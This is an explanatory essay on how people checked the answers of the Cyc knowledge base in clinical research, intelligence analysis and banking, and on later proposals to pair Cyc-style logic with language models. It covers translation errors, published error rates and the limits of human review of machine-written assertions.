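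Clinical researchers often want a list of patients with an unusual combination of treatments and complications. One asked whether surgeons had ever used a certain aortic valve, turned round, to replace a mitral valve, and how often infections followed. *A Semantic Web Content Repository for Clinical Research* (Ogbuji, Blackstone and Pierce, 2007), a case study by the clinic's own staff, explains that such questions were slow to answer partly because every medical discipline had built up its own special-purpose databases. A researcher therefore explained the question to a medically trained colleague, who passed it to a database specialist, often with several rounds of clarification. This took about a month on average, according to the clinic's email logs for 900 questions.

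With SRA, a researcher could ask which patients had a bloodstream infection less than a month after an aortic valve replacement as follows:

1. She types the question in English. The software picks out the terms it recognises, such as "AVR" for aortic valve replacement, and doesn't try to analyse the whole sentence.
2. It offers her possible fragments of a query, each written as an English phrase with blanks. It may include some that she didn't type, such as "the patient ID is ___", because researchers nearly always want that column. She highlights the fragments she meant.
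3. The software joins these into one formal query and shows her an English version.
4. It sends requests to the clinic's databases and combines the results into a table. She can click on an answer to see its justification in English.

In simplified CycL, with some invented names, the query from step 3 might be:

```
(and (isa ?SURGERY AorticValveReplacement)
     (patientTreated ?SURGERY ?PATIENT)
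     (isa ?INFECTION BloodstreamInfection)
     (patientInfected ?INFECTION ?PATIENT)
     (startsWithinDaysAfter ?INFECTION ?SURGERY 30))
```

The hard part of step 3 is working out which blanks stand for the same thing. Here `?PATIENT` appears twice, so the person with the infection has to be the person who had the surgery. With two different variables, the query would pair each surgery with every infection anyone at the clinic developed in the next month. Cyc's general knowledge rules out many wrong combinations. A surgery is an event and a valve is a solid object, so they can't share a variable, but a patient is a person and so can be the one who has the surgery. Lenat and colleagues report that, surprisingly often, only one combination makes sense.

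Cyc also connects the terms doctors use to the data in the databases. In one justification, the database recorded only that a patient had received a Model9000IDE, and Cyc supplied the fact that this model is a pericardial aortic valve. A doctor may also ask for patients with an enlarged left atrium, one of the chambers of the heart, while the database stores the atrium's diameter. Cyc has one rule that sets the cutoff for enlargement at 4.2 centimetres for men and another that sets it at 3.8 centimetres for women.

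A heart specialist can easily check a rule like that in English. The paper describes the second rule as applying to adult women, but the conditions in the printed CycL don't mention age. This may be harmless if the rule's context or the clinic's records cover only adults. If someone reused the rule at a children's hospital, it would probably miss girls whose atria are enlarged for their size but still under 3.8 centimetres.

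### What the researcher could correct

SRA gave its users several chances to notice a misunderstanding before they relied on an answer. They chose the fragments, read the English version of the query, and could replace a term with a broader or narrower one. An icon showed roughly how many answers to expect, so a researcher looking for a rare complication would be suspicious if it showed thousands. Answers also appeared as the software found them, so users who saw something wrong in the first few could stop the search, change the query and rerun it.

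English alone wasn't always clear enough. "Patients with an infection less than 30 days after surgery in 2009" could mean that the surgery took place in 2009 or that the infection did. A patient who had surgery on 20 December 2009 and an infection on 5 January 2010 matches only the first reading. Users had trouble keeping track of such conditions in words, so SRA also drew them on a timeline. This made the conditions easier to read without improving the English or teaching doctors CycL.

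Cycorp also made the system more predictable by leaving out Cyc's most sophisticated methods for analysing sentences. Lenat and colleagues explain that these methods weren't consistent or fast enough for a "predictable user experience". Someone who types a familiar term can expect to see the usual fragments, even if a more ambitious program would sometimes have interpreted the whole sentence.

All these checks work best for errors that a user can see. If the table includes a patient who doesn't belong, the researcher can open the justification for that row to find out why, but a patient who is wrongly missing has no row to check. If the hospital began using a new valve and nobody recorded in Cyc that it was pericardial, a search for pericardial valves would omit everyone who received it, and the table would look normal.

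Checking every row of a long table would also be impractical. One simple query returned 1,132 answers, and reading their justifications at a minute each would take about 19 hours. The justifications seem to have been longer than doctors wanted, since the team planned to remove obvious steps from them. The team had been surprised to find that condensing and formatting the output was one of the biggest influences on whether physicians used SRA directly.

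### How far anyone checked the answers

By 2010, most questions took 5 to 50 minutes to answer to the researcher's satisfaction, instead of 1 to 10 weeks. The speedup suggests that the system was useful, though part of the old delay was presumably time spent waiting for colleagues to reply. It doesn't show how accurate the patient lists were, because a researcher can be satisfied with a list that leaves patients out.

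The best outside evidence comes from the clinic's reports to national bodies. SRA was part of a larger project at the clinic, which in 2009 gained certification to submit data produced with the project's tools to databases run by the Society of Thoracic Surgeons and the American College of Cardiology. For these reports, the clinic repeatedly ran fixed sets of 275 and 256 queries. Staff could correct a query once and use the corrected version every quarter, and they could investigate if a figure suddenly changed. A researcher's new question has no such history, so the certification is only weak evidence about the accuracy of answers to new questions.

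The clinic had kept over 1,000 questions that its staff had turned into database queries by hand, which was enough for a direct test of SRA. The team could have put the same questions to SRA, compared its lists of patients with the staff's, and looked up any patient who appeared on only one list to see which was right. Lenat and colleagues proposed using the collection to train the system, but they don't report such a comparison or any error rate.

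### New answers from old assertions

The project enlarged Cyc by about 2 percent. In a 2019 presentation, Lenat put the addition at 120,000 assertions, or 0.5 percent of the knowledge base. Both percentages can be correct if Cyc had roughly quadrupled in size by then.

One extension of Cyc, for procedures in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart, needed about 500 new concepts and 6,500 assertions. About half of the assertions concerned language, such as the different names doctors use for a device. The rest were medical knowledge, and nearly all of those linked the new concepts to ones Cyc already had.

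To measure how much the older knowledge mattered, the team logged which assertions the system used. It answered each new question using hundreds that staff had entered before the project started in 2007. This is evidence against the suspicion that project answers came mostly from code written for the occasion, as the former employee catpolice described. But the log doesn't show whether the system needed all those assertions. A smaller ontology built for the hospital might have produced the same answers with fewer, especially since joining the fragments usually depended on type constraints and disjointness, as did the rejections that Legg and Sarjant found valuable.

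Lenat and colleagues expected some reuse but "were surprised to find" so much. They argued that picking out the reusable parts of Cyc in advance would be difficult and expensive. This is a good reason to keep the whole knowledge base available, but it also means its builders couldn't say beforehand which parts a medical question would use.

Answers that reuse existing assertions depend on more past edits than a doctor can see. Staff created the term for medical implants in 1999 and added assertions about it in eight of the next ten years. Each addition could help the clinic, but it could also change the clinic's answers even though no one there had edited anything. The fixed queries would catch some of these changes, but a new question has no earlier answer to compare against.

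### The Terrorism Knowledge Base

Cycorp used much the same approach for intelligence analysts. Its Terrorism Knowledge Base held over 200,000 assertions about more than 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. (A nonprofit organisation ran a public website with the same name, which Valceanu (2004), in *New Web Site Offers Extensive Information on Terrorist Incidents, Groups*, describes.)

Specialists entered facts through forms called Fact Sheets. The form for a group had fields such as its founding date and leaders. When an entry was ambiguous, the software listed possible meanings for the specialist to choose from. For "skating boy", these were a boy who is skating and a boy who skates professionally.

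Cycorp reported that specialists using the forms entered up to 100 facts an hour, a rate at which one person could enter 200,000 in about a working year. That is one fact every 36 seconds, whereas Cyc's assertions as a whole took several minutes each on average. The forms were faster because someone had already chosen the relation and the specialist only had to supply a date or a name. The rate shows that specialists can add familiar kinds of facts quickly, but not that they could write rules, which had caused much of the difficulty in DARPA's trials.

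Analysts built their queries from fragments, as the doctors did. Some queries were easy to reason about, because anyone can predict that an extra condition will shorten a list. For example, a search for terrorist organisations founded in 1991 returned six, and restricting it to Islamic groups left two. A search for terrorists and the biological agents each could learn to make returned a list that included a member of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult. To predict that list, an analyst would have to know how Cyc's rules define being able to learn something, which the query doesn't show.

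A published conversation with Cyc, though not with this knowledge base, shows how clarification and explanation could help. In Fox News' *Interacting with the common sense computer*, a user asks whom India might attack, and Cyc asks whether the user means whom India is able to attack or whom it is likely to attack. Later the user asks whether India would use biological weapons against Pakistan. Cyc gives a reason for yes, that India has such weapons and Pakistan is its enemy, and one for no, that India has joined the treaty banning them. Because Cyc states these reasons, a reader who doubts that India has biological weapons can check that claim.

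### One published error rate

Cycorp also wrote software to fill in Fact Sheets automatically from the web, and its staff tested the software on 24 famous people. The test produced one of the few published error rates for knowledge entering Cyc.

| Outcome | Distinct statements |
| --- | --- |
| Reflected the web page, and already in Cyc | 30 |
| Reflected the web page, and new | 66 |
| Did not reflect the page, and Cyc's checks rejected it | 4 |
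| Did not reflect the page, but the software accepted it | 37 |

Cycorp gave the error rate as 27 percent, or 37 of 137 statements. But that total includes 30 statements that were already in Cyc and so added nothing. Of the 103 new statements that the software accepted, 37 (36 percent) were wrong. The checks caught only 4 of the 41 wrong statements. A statement also counted as correct if it matched a mistaken web page, such as one that said President Franklin Pierce died in 1809 instead of 1869.

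These figures don't apply to facts that specialists typed in, and the software was experimental. Its designers expected analysts to review the results and delete the bad ones. An analyst could easily reject "Germany sells its soul", which the software found on a web page and took literally. But an analyst who had never heard of Ed Buckham might accept the claim that he founded the Philippine group Abu Sayyaf. Buckham founded the Alexander Strategy Group, and both organisations use the initials ASG. The false claim still satisfies the obvious type constraint, since founders are usually people.

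### A thousand dolphins

The best-known unexpected conclusion in this field predates the Terrorism Knowledge Base. According to a 2003 press report, Cyc generated a scenario in which terrorists attacked the Hoover Dam with a school of 1,000 dolphins, trained by al-Qaeda and carrying explosives.

The report doesn't include Cyc's reasoning, but a few sensible rules could lead to the dolphin plan. For example, people can train dolphins, dolphins can carry things through water, and a dam has water behind it. Each rule is readable, but someone who read all three would be unlikely to foresee the plan. Almost anyone who saw the plan could reject it using the common sense Cyc was supposed to supply, because al-Qaeda would have to acquire a thousand dolphins and move them to a desert reservoir unnoticed.

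The task was to imagine attacks that analysts might have overlooked, so a program that produced only what they expected would have been useless. Cycorp advertises "novel and unexpected results" as an advantage of Cyc, and says that some of its most dramatic applications generate "what if" scenarios. Unpredictable suggestions are acceptable if a person judges each one before acting on it.

The same press report credited Cyc with suggesting that terrorists might send anthrax through the mail six months before it happened. That is much more impressive if Cyc proposed ten scenarios than if it proposed ten thousand. Without the complete list, readers can't judge from the anthrax and dolphin examples how good Cyc's suggestions usually were.

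### Checking a lead in a bank

Accounts of other commercial uses rarely explain how anyone checked the output. MIT Technology Review reported in 2016 that Cyc had found one "potential" case of insider dealing, but didn't report the outcome. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. An investigator can understand this inference immediately and check it by asking the two people or their colleagues. But the same rule would connect every other pair of employees who had sat next to each other, so its value depends on how many such leads turn out to be innocent.

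Cycorp says users can audit each step of Cyc's reasoning and, if they disagree, supply their own knowledge to override it in that context. This lets a bank correct its own application without affecting anyone else's, but the correction may not reach other clients, whose applications could repeat the mistake.

In another case, Cycorp built an application for a company's network security by enlarging the knowledge base by only one ten-thousandth. If Cyc then had 25 million assertions, Cycorp added about 2,500. A person could read these in a week, at a minute each, but the application could also draw on the 25 million already there.

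### Why these systems were easier to understand

The clinic's system had a narrow vocabulary that covered heart surgery almost completely, whereas Cyc had a matching concept for only about 24 percent of the 126,000 Wikipedia pages that people opened most in a typical hour. Medical terms also tend to have few meanings, and the team needed only 29 example sentences to train the filter that discarded unlikely meanings.

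With guided queries, users did not have to search for the right terms, a task that had frustrated Conesa's group and others. A doctor who sees "the patient ID is ___" only has to recognise it as what she meant. But knowledge engineers had to work with medical experts to write, by hand, the assertions that determined which fragments each medical term would bring up. Lenat and colleagues say this was possible because the field was fairly narrow.

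The users were experts too. A heart surgeon has a rough idea of how common a complication is, and an intelligence analyst may recognise most of the groups on a list. Project Halo's chemistry professors were also experts, but they graded arguments, while the clinic's researchers mostly wanted to know which patients met their conditions. The formal query lists those conditions in a few lines. If the query's terms mean what the researcher thinks they mean and the records are complete, she can work out whether a given patient belongs in the table without following the engine's search.

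These advantages may shrink as an application spreads. The clinic planned to add heart failure, transplants and infectious disease, and the team didn't yet know how well each part of SRA would handle questions that crossed departments. Abbreviations also become more ambiguous. A heart specialist uses "MI" for myocardial infarction, or heart attack, but it means Michigan in the team's example of a search for nose operations in "TX or MI".

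## Proposals to join Cyc-style logic to language models

At the Cleveland Clinic, experts had to hand-write the assertions linking doctors' words to fragments of a query. Large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to respond to whatever a person types, can handle ordinary English on almost any subject without this preparation. But nobody can trace a model's answer to an assertion and the person who entered it, as they can in Cyc. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models. People could then question Cyc and add to it without learning CycL, but they would depend on a language model to translate for them, and nobody can read how it works.

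### Sixteen requirements for trustworthy AI

Lenat and Marcus list 16 capabilities that a general AI needs before people can trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. The grouping in this table isn't theirs.

| What the requirements demand | Requirements |
| --- | --- |
| Several kinds of reasoning | Deduction, induction (generalising from cases), analogy, and abduction (inferring the best explanation) |
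| A language as expressive as English | Quantifiers such as "every" and "some", and modals such as "believes that" and "hopes that" |
| Coping with exceptions and disagreement | Revising conclusions, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping contexts apart |
| Knowledge of itself and other people | Explaining its answers, knowing what it does and doesn't know, and modelling what others know and want |
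| Acceptable conduct | Explicit ethical principles that everyone affected can inspect |
| Practical capacity | Enough speed, enough skill with language and the physical world, and broad, deep knowledge |

The requirement about quantifiers applies to sentences such as "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother." They have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king, not one mother. A system that translates English into logic has to get this distinction right each time.

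The requirement to explain answers means that answers must be traceable to basic facts with known sources. The requirement about self-knowledge resembles knowledge of coverage, except that the machine must have it instead of its users. None of the 16 requirements is that people be able to predict the system's answers, though Lenat and Marcus complain that the results of language models are unpredictable. Cyc would also have had trouble meeting such a requirement.

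### Which criticisms of language models have lasted

Lenat and Marcus support their criticisms with mistakes that chatbots made in 2023 or earlier. ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It gave a wrong answer about whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they weren't round. When a doctor asked it for a source, it invented a journal article and attributed it to real researchers. Language models have improved so much since then that these examples are poor evidence about those in use in 2026.

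An older argument for Cyc has also weakened. In 1995 Lenat thought a program would need common sense that somebody had already written down to work out whether "they" in a sentence meant the police or the demonstrators. The Winograd schema challenge tests programs on sentences of this kind. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) point out that programs now do well on the challenge without the explicit common sense it was meant to test.

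The criticism of language models' explanations has held up better. A language model can write a clear account of its reasoning, but that account is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) still call such accounts rationalisations after the fact. They aren't neutral, since they build rival systems based on explicit knowledge, but these accounts do differ from Cyc's stored proofs, which record how it derived an answer.

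### Five ways to connect Cyc to a language model

The simplest of Lenat and Marcus's five proposals is to have Cyc check a language model's output and reject falsehoods. Each system could also try to explain the opposite of the other's output. Cyc can check a claim only where it has a relevant argument. If a chatbot's output includes the claim that an obscure painter was born in Leeds and Cyc has no information about her, Cyc can't confirm or reject it.

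Cyc could also supply text for training models. People rarely write that cats can breathe, because everyone knows it. Cyc can derive such statements, and Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from its assertions could yield tens of billions of them. However, these statements hold only by default, so some will be false. Training also discards the record of where each statement came from, and that record is one of the main things Cyc offers.

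Another proposal is to use Cyc to extend what a model can output. Cyc would infer what follows from the last few statements in a conversation and pass its conclusions to the model, which would put them into natural English.

Cyc could also provide explanations. Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic that used statistics to link patients' mutations to their diseases. Many of the links were noise, so Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. In one example, a mutation affects a gene, the gene's protein affects a chemical reaction, and about ten steps later the patient develops osteoporosis unusually early. The chain also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the records.

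Tracing a chain of reasoning from the mutation to the disease is a very good use of a proof, because it gives people something new to check. But the chain explains why the mutation might cause the disease, not how the statistical program found the link. Similarly, if Cyc proves something a chatbot said, the proof shows why the statement is true but not why the chatbot said it, so someone who reads the proof still can't predict what the chatbot will say next.

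The remaining proposal is for the model to translate English into CycL and suggest new assertions. Someone asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate a question about whether "you" had touched something blue in the French capital on 25 September 2022. Its answer looked almost right to the Cyc team for a moment. It had a blue object, a location in Paris and the correct date, but it ended with this line:

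```
(touched ?object ?date)
```

The Cyc team reads the formula as stating that the date is touching the object. The formula also omits the person addressed as "you", and several relations have the wrong names or the wrong number of arguments. Familiar names made it look better than it was, even to people who read CycL professionally.

Lenat and Marcus thought it might still be easier for Cyc to repair garbled CycL than to translate English on its own. They also suggested a way to improve the model's translations. Cyc can already turn its assertions into English, so the model could translate that English back into CycL, and Cyc could correct the result against the original. This would provide millions of exercises with known answers, but they would all be in the stilted English of Cyc's templates. A model that did well on "Termites typically eat wood" could still misread "Grebes have small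 wings".

Apart from GPT-3's one sentence and the project on mutations, which didn't involve a language model, the paper describes no trials of these connections.

### How a valid proof can give false assurance

Suppose a hospital's chatbot says, "Only pharmacists can open the drug safe," and the hospital uses Cyc to check it. Here is an invented set of assertions:

1. Every pharmacist has the code for the drug safe.
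2. Anyone who has the code for the drug safe can open it.
3. Leo has the code for the drug safe.
4. Leo is a porter.
5. No porter is a pharmacist.

A language model first has to translate the chatbot's claim. With invented names, a correct translation is:

```
(implies (canOpen ?X DrugSafe)
         (isa ?X Pharmacist))
```

This means that anyone who can open the safe is a pharmacist. Cyc can disprove this because assertions 2 and 3 imply that Leo can open the safe, and 4 and 5 imply that he isn't a pharmacist. The hospital learns that the chatbot was wrong.

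Now suppose the model gets the two halves the wrong way round:

```
(implies (isa ?X Pharmacist)
         (canOpen ?X DrugSafe))
```

This means that every pharmacist can open the safe. Cyc can prove it in two steps. By assertion 1, any pharmacist has the code, so by assertion 2, any pharmacist can open the safe. The assertions are true and the reasoning is valid, but Cyc has proved a different claim from the chatbot's. If the software simply marks the chatbot's statement as proved, the hospital will be more confident of something false than it would have been without Cyc.

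Translation isn't the only step that can fail:

| Failure | What happens in the example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | "Only pharmacists" becomes "every pharmacist" | Cyc proves the wrong claim |
| Missing knowledge | Nobody recorded that Leo has the code | Cyc can't disprove the claim |
| Wrong context | Leo's code was for a safe that the hospital has replaced, but the query uses the old records | Cyc may reject a true claim |
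| Timeout | The search ends before it reaches Leo | Cyc can't disprove the claim |

If the knowledge base also has a default rule that people who can open a drug safe are normally pharmacists, missing knowledge or a timeout could even lead Cyc to accept the chatbot's claim.

The best protection against the mistranslation is to show the user what Cyc proved, in English, next to what the chatbot said. Most people would notice that "Every pharmacist can open the drug safe" is a different claim, but they might miss a subtler difference, such as two senses of "inpatient".

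Proof software can't catch such a mistake by itself. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which a translator reverses a "greater than" sign. Both versions are satisfiable, meaning that each is true in some situation, so a program that checks only for this passes both. For example, a discount for people over 65 could become a discount for people under 65, and the program would accept either rule. The researchers trained a model to compare the English with the formula and score how well they match. This may catch many mistakes, but it leaves the final judgement about meaning to another neural network.

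### Checking chatbots against written policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that works along these lines, though without Cyc. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy:

1. A language model translates the policy into formal rules. The company's experts can inspect and correct them.
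2. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the answer into the vocabulary of those rules.
3. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, compares the translations with each other. By default the service reports that a translation is ambiguous unless all of them agree.
4. The solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or could be true or false.

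In one example, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. People over 65 get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is 10 percent tax. A visitor over 65 has $35.40 and asks if she can visit in the low season. The chatbot says no, which looks right:

```
Fee:       0.60 × 37.50 + 10 = 32.50
With tax:  1.10 × 32.50      = 35.75
```

But the park also sells credits at 60 cents each, and each is worth a dollar towards the fee. If she uses credits, her discount falls to 25 percent, but she can buy 15 of them for $9:

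```
Fee:       0.75 × 37.50 + 10    = 38.125
Expense:   9 + (38.125 − 15)    = 32.125
With tax:  1.10 × 32.125        = 35.3375
```

So she can get in with about six cents to spare. Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly classified the chatbot's answer as following from the policy. The solver found the case with credits, the kind of exception that people overlook.

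The service reported that the chatbot's answer could be true or false, depending on whether the visitor uses credits. This is correct for the formal statement, which means roughly "she doesn't get in". But someone who asks "Can I visit?" usually wants to know if there is any way to get in, and there is, so the chatbot's answer was wrong. All three translations matched, and the service gave them its highest confidence score. Here the user can work out the right answer from the two cases the service displays.

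An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, tested the service on 1,689 statements, of which 1,131 followed from the relevant policy and 558 didn't. They compared it with language models that judged the statements directly. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Method | Valid statements approved | Other statements approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
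| AWS, with three translations that agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| AWS, with one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

They report a "soundness" of 99.4 percent for the version with three translations. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100 percent. The relevant figure for a user who sees an approval is in the last column, which shows that about one approval in 18 was wrong.

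The service approved only 15 percent of the valid statements, but it let through only 10 of the 558 statements that it should have stopped, while the best judge in the table let through 49. A bank that mainly fears giving customers false information might reasonably choose the service, though a customer who just wants useful answers would be better off with the judge. AWS lets users set a confidence threshold for the translation when they test a policy.

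The wrong approvals are more likely to come from mistakes in translating the policy or the statements than from the solver's reasoning. Requiring the models to agree did reduce wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it removes only the mistakes that the models don't share. Three models that each misread 10 percent of sentences will all misread the same sentence only once in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but it could be once in ten if they tend to misread the same sentences, as people often do.

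The service also has some of Cyc's old problems on a smaller scale. Its software merges variables with similar descriptions, so it might combine the ward's inpatients with the insurer's. An and colleagues recommend having people read the rules but admit that this is hard when many complex rules interact, so they also generate test cases automatically. Such checking is easier for one company's refund policy than for Cyc, because there are fewer rules and an expert can know what the policy is supposed to imply.

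### Using disagreement to find unclear English

Two correct translations can disagree when the original sentence has two meanings. Suppose the requirements for an infusion pump include "The pump must stop or sound an alarm and notify the nurse." One translation might require the pump to notify the nurse in every case, and another only when the alarm sounds.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system that uses disagreements between translations of the same requirement to find ambiguities its writer may have missed in the requirements for medical devices. VERIMED also uses a solver to find counterexamples, which helped most in correcting answers to questions about the requirements. This approach is promising for Cyc-style knowledge because engineers can clarify a sentence they know about instead of reading the whole knowledge base.

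Other researchers have given the model formal rules before it answers instead of applying them afterward. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a financial assistant whose prompt includes the rules in both formal and English versions. Including the rules might help the model follow them, but it doesn't prove that the model did.

In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook said that most companies building large language models were now working on such hybrids. He helped develop the AWS service, so he has a commercial reason to think so.

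### Letting language models extend a knowledge base

The research closest to Cyc comes from Forbus's group at Northwestern. Its Companion system uses CycL, microtheories and NextKB, the knowledge base that grew out of OpenCyc. Nakos and Forbus explained in *Using Large Language Models in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* why the group was using BERT, an early language model, alongside its own software for understanding English.

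Nakos and Forbus (2025), in *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture*, describe an experiment by their colleague Danilo Ribeiro in which a Companion learned facts by reading. Analogy first suggested a fact. For example, a training sentence about bees having stingers helped the system turn "Male deer have antlers" into:

```
(properPhysicalPartTypes (MaleFn Deer) Antler)
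```

The system used analogy to suggest facts, and a version of BERT, trained further on facts from the knowledge base, judged whether each suggestion was plausible. From 2,679 articles in Simple English Wikipedia, the system extracted 976 facts using 58 relations. Of these, 71.4 percent were correct and about 280 were wrong. BERT's filtering made the results much more accurate than analogy alone, and a newer model would probably do better.

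How to merge such facts into NextKB was still an open question in 2025. The system has to choose a microtheory for each fact and decide what to do if it conflicts with existing knowledge. The group records the source of every fact, which makes later corrections easier. If a web page turns out to be unreliable, the system can remove the facts that came only from that page. This helps less when the source is right but the software misread a few of its sentences, because the errors are mixed in with correct facts from the same source.

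Nirenburg and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude 4.5, to extend OntoAgent, a system with about 9,000 concepts and 30,000 word senses that people built over three decades. They gave it a short set of instructions for replacing a fuse on a ship. OntoAgent's own language software found six unknown words, two missing senses of known words, and the phrase "power panel", whose meaning it couldn't fully work out. These gaps defined what the model had to learn.

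For "holder", the model considered concepts connected with similar words, such as "socket" and "bracket". Because the instructions were to insert the fuse into the holder, a holder had to be something one can insert things into. The model proposed a container that people use for holding. It wrote nine dictionary entries in all and created two new concepts, one for power panels and one for amperage. All of them passed the system's automatic checks.

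This is much better than GPT-3's attempt at CycL, though the tasks and the formal languages were different. But one entry shows that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that an entry is correct. The model connected "fuse" to the existing concept for a circuit breaker, with some extra conditions, and its new concept for a power panel lists circuit breakers and a door as parts. A circuit breaker can be reset, but a blown fuse has to be replaced, so an agent that relied on the general concept might try to reset the fuse when the task is to replace it. The extra conditions may prevent this, but the checks don't require them to. The checks establish only that a circuit breaker is a physical object and can therefore be part of a device.

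Cyc's checks had also missed most of the mistakes in facts that software extracted from the web. Nirenburg and colleagues call their experiment a test of viability. They tried one text, from a field with concrete vocabulary, and didn't measure accuracy on a larger scale or how much time the model saved.

They also describe the model's steps in detail but say that this account was reconstructed afterwards and may not match what the model computed. A reader who doubts a machine-written entry can still examine the evidence in the text, but can't be sure why the model wrote the entry and has no human author to ask.

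### Cyc as a vocabulary for neural networks

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, proposed paying Cycorp to release all of Cyc so that researchers could use it to interpret trained networks. They would try to match patterns inside a network to Cyc's terms, which suit this better than English words because Cyc can give each meaning of a word its own term. Cyc's assertions could also help test the matches. If many of the assertions about birds seemed to conflict with what the network had learned, researchers would suspect that they had matched the wrong pattern to Bird.

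This is a sensible test, but passing it wouldn't prove that a match was right. "C204s normally fly" fits insects as well as birds, and even a large set of assertions may fit more than one pattern. Researchers would also have to understand Cyc's terms. Medelyan and Legg asked six people to match Cyc terms to Wikipedia articles, and the six often disagreed.

The writer Gwern replied that researchers could already extract common-sense knowledge from language models. He guessed that Cycorp would cost about $25 million, based on an assumed revenue of $5 million a year, and thought the money would be better spent on existing models. Byrnes doubted that software could generate labels as clear as Cyc's, such as one for "friend" in the Quaker sense. Gwern answered that failing to extract knowledge from a model doesn't show that the model lacks it. That is true, but it makes a model's contents hard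 to determine. Cyc has the same problem when a query fails, though someone with access can search its assertions directly.

By January 2026, Byrnes had no special attachment to Cyc. He still wanted a very large, open knowledge base that people could read, but he was happy for machines to build it if they could do it better and more cheaply. He thought there was perhaps an even chance that developers of future AI wouldn't use such a knowledge base, or that it would be only slightly more useful than a mediocre one.

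### Less writing, more reviewing

In a paper that came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers, Chaudhri and colleagues call for a new public knowledge base in the spirit of Cyc, made of modules that engineers could install as easily as other software. They suggest that language models could supply knowledge, interview experts, and help casual users understand and add to a knowledge base too large to learn directly. But they call human oversight "indispensable" and expect people to check what the models produce.

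A person reviewing machine-written assertions could, by a rough calculation, add about four times as many correct ones an hour as a person writing them by hand. By 1995 Cyc's staff had averaged about 12 minutes per assertion, or five an hour. Suppose a reviewer can check 30 an hour, 71.4 percent of them are correct, as in the Companion experiment, and the reviewer misses one wrong assertion in five. The reviewer would then accept about 21 correct assertions an hour, but about 7 percent of everything accepted would be wrong. A knowledge base of a million assertions built this way would contain over 70,000 false ones.

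A better model would help a lot. If 95 percent of its suggestions were correct and the reviewer still missed one mistake in five, only about 1 percent of the accepted assertions would be wrong. The reviewer might miss more, though, because it is hard to stay alert when nearly everything is right. Besides judging whether a sentence is true, reviewers have to check whether the formula matches it, which context it belongs in, and whether it duplicates something under another name. These checks could easily take more than two minutes. It is even harder to check which conclusions elsewhere a new assertion might reverse.

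People could end up doing more reviewing in total even if each assertion takes less work, because models can propose assertions much faster than people can read them. Nirenburg and colleagues plan to keep people as validators, but in their current design people review only the entries that the software flags, so an entry that is wrong but consistent with everything else is added without anyone reading it.

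Reviewers may also become harder to find. Chaudhri and colleagues report that fewer students and researchers are entering knowledge representation, and that there are no plans to replace many of its teachers when they retire. Cyc's ontologists learned its vocabulary partly by writing with it every day. People who only approve a model's suggestions get less of that practice, and may be less likely to notice when a formula doesn't mean what its familiar names suggest.
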